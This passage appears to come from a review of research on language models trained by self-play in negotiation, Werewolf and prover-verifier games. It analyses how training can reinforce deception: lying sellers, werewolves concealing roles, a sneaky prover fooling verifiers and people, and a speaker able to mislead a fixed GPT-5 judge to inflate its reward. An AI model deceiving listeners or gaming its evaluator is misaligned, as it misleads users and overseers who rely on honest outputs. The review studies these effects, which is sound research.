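Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, reused the game of dividing books, hats and balls, but let the partner change. Two copies of GPT-3.5 chat about how to divide the items, then each privately writes down what it will take. If the two lists are compatible, each player scores points according to its own private values. Otherwise both score nothing. Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is its own score and Y is its partner's. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, the usual mixed-motive game when λ is 0, and zero-sum when λ is −1.

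Liao and colleagues trained the model for ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and they fine-tuned it to imitate the dialogues that had earned more than average. The same weights played both sides, so the partner changed only ten times. The researchers also recruited people online to play against the model.

| Game | Partner | Score before | Best score after | Deals before | Deals after |
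|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Mixed-motive | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. The untrained model often invented items or contradicted itself. When mixed-motive games with people ended in a deal, later versions scored no better than earlier ones, so the model had not learned to bargain.

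Lewis and colleagues saw deception increase with training. In Liao and colleagues' mixed-motive games, however, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 percent, which they take as a sign that mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict. The evidence for this is thin, because inconsistent messages include impossible offers and broken agreements as well as lies about a player's values, and the share could have fallen because the model made fewer mistakes.

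In the zero-sum game, self-play produced a private convention. The model learned to write down the items its partner should receive instead of its own. Both copies did this, so their lists matched. When the model played with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal.

### A filter that discards refusals

The training method also affected whether the model could learn to refuse a bad deal. In the zero-sum version, a player that expects to lose from a deal can submit a list that doesn't match, and both players get zero. But Liao and colleagues kept only games with a positive score and zero-scoring games that ended in a deal, so the examples the model imitated contained no refusals.

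Such a filter could teach the buyer a losing policy in the sale game. Suppose the seller always says "good" and the buyer buys with probability t. The seller averages t and the buyer averages −0.2t, so the average over both players is 0.4t. A refusal earns the buyer 0 and a bad purchase earns −1, both below that average. The filter therefore keeps only the buyer dialogues in which the buyer bought and the item was good. A model that imitates them will buy every time, although buying loses 0.2 on average.

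The problem goes away if buyers are compared only with other buyers. Their average is −0.2t, so every refusal survives, along with the 40 percent of purchases that turned out well. If the model copies these proportions exactly, each round multiplies the odds of buying by 0.4:

t′/(1 − t′) = 0.4 · t/(1 − t).

A buyer that starts by trusting the seller 95 percent of the time will trust it 16 percent of the time after five rounds and 0.2 percent after ten. Pooling the averages could reverse what the listener learns in a sale, but it probably matters less with books, hats and balls, where both players have the same kind of role.

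### Self-play on many games

Later projects avoid this problem. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained one model to play both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, with a separate running average for each side of each game. It also tested fixed opponents, but those runs tended to stall once the model had learned to exploit the opponent's habits, whereas in self-play the opponent kept improving.

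In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 29 families of games, most of them written by another language model. Their model first imitated a larger model's play, then played copies of itself in 22 of the families for 200 updates of 128 decisions each, or 25,600 decisions in total. Each run in the 7,000-run comparison described earlier lasted 10 million steps, about 390 times as many, and exploitability was still falling when the runs ended. The two training lengths are only loosely comparable, because a language model begins with some idea of how to play.

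Self-play was meant to improve reasoning, and it raised one model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9 percent. Its effect on play was modest. In game variants the model had not trained on, it won 39.7 percent of short matches against a fixed model of similar size before self-play and 42.5 percent after. In card games, where players can bluff, its win rate rose from 40.1 to 40.7 percent.

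The models played both sides of every game equally often, so an equilibrium policy would at least have broken even on average. A model must therefore have been some distance from equilibrium in any variant where it lost more than half its matches to a fixed opponent. Some of the losses may have come from illegal moves, which counted as defeats.

Training shows signs of more progress in the simplest games. When Li and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, the share of games ending in a draw rose from 7–13 percent to 25–31 percent. Perfect players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, so the models were probably getting closer to equilibrium there. But Tic-Tac-Toe has no hidden information, and in the trading games the players choose swaps from a menu instead of writing to each other.

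### Werewolves, villagers and a fixed judge

In Werewolf, players have a direct reason to mislead one another in words, because a few hidden werewolves try to avoid discovery while everyone discusses whom to vote out. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play every part. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, discounted if they were eliminated early, and the others received nothing. Training passed once through about 3,200 samples in batches of 16, or roughly 200 batches.

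Both deceiving and detecting deception correlated with survival. Surviving werewolves concealed their identity in 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those voted out earlier. One pretended to be the Seer, a villager whose information the others rely on. Surviving villagers recognised deception in 51 percent of interactions, compared with 34 percent for eliminated ones. These figures do not compare the model before and after training, so they do not show how much of either skill came from self-play.

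When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. Jiang and colleagues tested their model against the untrained one, so the trained speakers made this gain against listeners who had not trained with them. The gain might have been much smaller against villagers that had learned alongside these werewolves.

The same researchers also trained a model on role-played conversations, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over apples. GPT-5 set the reward by scoring each participant on whether it had reached its goals, how believable it was and several other qualities. Training updated the conversation partner but not GPT-5. A speaker that misled GPT-5 into thinking the conversation had gone better than it had would therefore get a higher reward, however sceptical its partner became.

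*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the listener has reason to be suspicious from the first message. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it without realizing it. The defender wins by guessing the word first. One model played both roles for three rounds of training. In each round, a frozen copy of the model generated the games, and the researchers then trained the model on the results.

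Some research called self-play has no listener to mislead. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, one model writes training tasks and then learns to solve them.

| Study | Game | Amount of self-play | Tests of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Dividing items by chat | 10 rounds of 500 games | Scores with a copy and with people |
| Cheng and colleagues | Secret word | 3 rounds | Reasoning benchmarks |
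| Jiang and colleagues | Werewolf; role-played conversations | About 200 batches of 16, for each | Play against the untrained model |
| Li and colleagues | 22 families of board, card and trading games | 200 updates of 128 decisions | Reasoning benchmarks; play against a fixed model |

None of the tests in the table measures exploitability. In most of these games, measuring it would require training a new opponent against the finished model, as researchers did with Go programs. Kuhn poker is an exception because it has only twelve situations in which a player must choose. Anyone who recorded how often a model bets, calls and folds in each could calculate its exploitability exactly.

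Using one network for both roles may help the listener, since a model that has learned to bluff might recognise a bluff more easily. But the model then plays only against its current self, which leaves it with the usual blind spots of self-play, such as the claim about the mechanic. And because every game trains both roles, the designers cannot easily let the listener learn faster than the speaker.

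### A listener retrained in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues trained the listener separately in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their listener, the verifier, was a small model that judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They used reinforcement learning to train a larger model, the prover, in two modes. When the verifier accepted a solution, the prover earned reward in its helpful mode if the solution was correct and in its sneaky mode if it was wrong. The researchers then trained the verifier on the prover's solutions and began another round.

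Over the rounds the verifier became harder to fool, as the second premise predicts. Unlike most buyers, it learned from the solutions it rejected as well as those it accepted, because an answer key showed whether each one was right. It also faced a speaker whose only task was to find its weaknesses.

As training went on, people who checked solutions under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover had practised against an increasingly careful verifier, while the people, like the newcomers in the sale game, had no such practice. Unlike those newcomers, they faced a speaker whose tricks had improved.

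### Trust that takes long to unlearn

A strong habit changes slowly because the model rarely tries anything else. In a basic policy gradient method, the average change in the log-odds of a choice is

η · p(1 − p) · A,

where p is the probability of the choice, A is how much more it earns than the alternative, and η is the step size. At even odds p(1 − p) is 0.25. For a buyer that trusts 99 percent of claims it is about 0.01, so the same loss teaches the buyer 25 times more slowly.

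Suppose a seller at first lies about 1 percent of bad items, and the buyer trusts 99 percent of the items the seller calls good. While the buyer is this trusting, the seller earns about 0.6 more per item by always lying than by being honest. The buyer does better by trusting the seller until the seller lies about two thirds of bad items, so up to that point training makes the buyer more trusting.

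With η = 1, the seller reaches that point after about 190 updates, and the buyer needs about 900 more before it declines half of the items called good. The step size is arbitrary, but the ratio between these two times does not depend on it. For more than four fifths of the combined time, the company has a seller that usually lies about bad items and a buyer that usually believes it. If both habits start at 90 percent, the whole process is about seven times faster, but the buyer's part still takes four times as long as the seller's.

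The same arithmetic partly protects honesty. If a model almost never lies, training has few lies to reinforce, and a short run may end before lying becomes common.

Luck slows the buyer's learning further. A lie to a credulous buyer always works, so the seller gets a clear signal, but each purchase wins or loses the buyer 1, with an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. It takes about 96 purchases for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. If Li and colleagues had spread their 25,600 decisions evenly across the families of games, each family would have received about 1,160, shared between two players and several variants.

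### Penalties, exploration and wording

Designers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference policy, partly to keep its language human. The penalty can also keep the model credulous, as in the earlier example of the trusting magnet. Cheng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting point while it imitated GPT-4, and then from its previous copy during self-play, but Li and colleagues used no such penalty in self-play.

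Resetting the reference every round let the buyer in the magnet example lose its trust within a few rounds, but a stronger penalty makes this much slower. With a penalty ten times as strong, the buyer's trust falls only from 95 percent to 91 percent in three rounds.

In the 7,000-run comparison, the successful methods all had a strong bonus for varied choices. Li and colleagues used no such bonus, and adding one to a language model may not have the same effect. If each message makes clear which move it expresses, its randomness splits into two parts:

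H(message) = H(move) + H(wording | move),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Choosing evenly between honesty and lying contributes 1 bit. Ten words with four equally likely options each contribute 20. A bonus for varied text can therefore reward a seller for finding new ways to phrase one lie, while doing little to make it try honesty or to make the buyer try refusing.

The number of possible messages is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten. Most are nonsense, and a language model, unlike a table of message values, can generalise from one phrasing to another, but it doesn't always do so. Li and colleagues varied the labels and layout of their games without changing the rules. A model that had fully learned the games would do equally well with every layout, but average results in the same game still varied considerably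 between layouts late in training.

The choice of language matters too. In *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), small models played themselves at six games in eight languages, with the cards and rules unchanged. In Kuhn poker, Qwen3-4B bluffed with the jack, the weakest card, more than twice as often in some languages as in others. This suggests that scepticism learned in one language may not carry over fully to another, which would let a speaker avoid it by switching languages. It does not prove that the model was away from equilibrium, because at equilibrium the first player can bluff with anything from none to a third of its jacks.

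All the models trained by self-play in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Jiang and colleagues found that very small models lose track of long conversations and repeat other players' words, and they call for tests on larger ones. A more capable listener might become suspicious after far fewer bad purchases, but a more capable speaker might also find better lies, so it is unclear which side would gain from larger models.

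### Equilibria over a menu of moves

Because the number of possible messages is vast, Gemp and colleagues solve a smaller game, in which each player chooses from a short menu of instructions and a language model writes the actual message. The menu lists tones such as "assertive" and "submissive" in a fruit-trading game, three styles of argument in debates, and days of the week in scheduling. Another language model reads the finished conversation and calculates the payoffs.

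With so few moves, a standard algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium. The researchers used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which each player repeatedly estimates how much it would have gained by acting differently at each decision, then shifts toward the better actions. They put the algorithm's recommendation in the model's prompt and did not change the model's weights.

They measured exploitability over 200 generated games of each type and compared it with how much a player gained by following the solver when both had started without its guidance.

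| Game | Exploitability within the menu | Gain from following the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Trading fruit | 0.009 | 0.038 |

These figures are low, but they cover only deviations on the menu and depend on the models following their instructions. In debates, a separate model identified the intended style from the text in 75 of 100 cases.

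A trader can lie in a submissive style as easily as in an assertive one. To test honesty, the menu could instead offer the instructions "report the quality truthfully" and "call the item good". The solver would then work on the sale game with a real language model as the listener, and researchers could estimate the exploitation gain by comparing the payoffs from the two instructions. They would still miss the claim about the mechanic unless someone thought to add it to the menu.

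Gemp and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by expanding the menu of instructions. They used PSRO, the population method described earlier, to generate candidates at random and keep whichever did best against the current equilibrium. In fruit trading, it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". They acknowledge that a finite number of steps cannot cover all of language. Running the conversations also takes a lot of compute, because a model must generate new text for every branch of the game.

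They also trained a small network to predict the solver's choices from the conversation so far, which removes the need to solve each new game. Players at an approximate equilibrium could choose between a model guided by this network and an unguided one. They picked the guided model about 76 percent of the time in fruit trading but only about 44 percent of the time in scheduling, so the guidance did not help in every game.

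Xu, Gu and colleagues took a related approach to Werewolf in 2025, but drew the set of strategies from the model's own play. Their method groups the model's statements into a limited number of strategies, solves the resulting smaller game, and fine-tunes the model toward the solution. It then repeats the process with new statements, so the set of strategies can expand as the model changes. The result depends on the grouping, because the solver treats two false claims in the same group as one move, even if listeners have learned to doubt only one of them.
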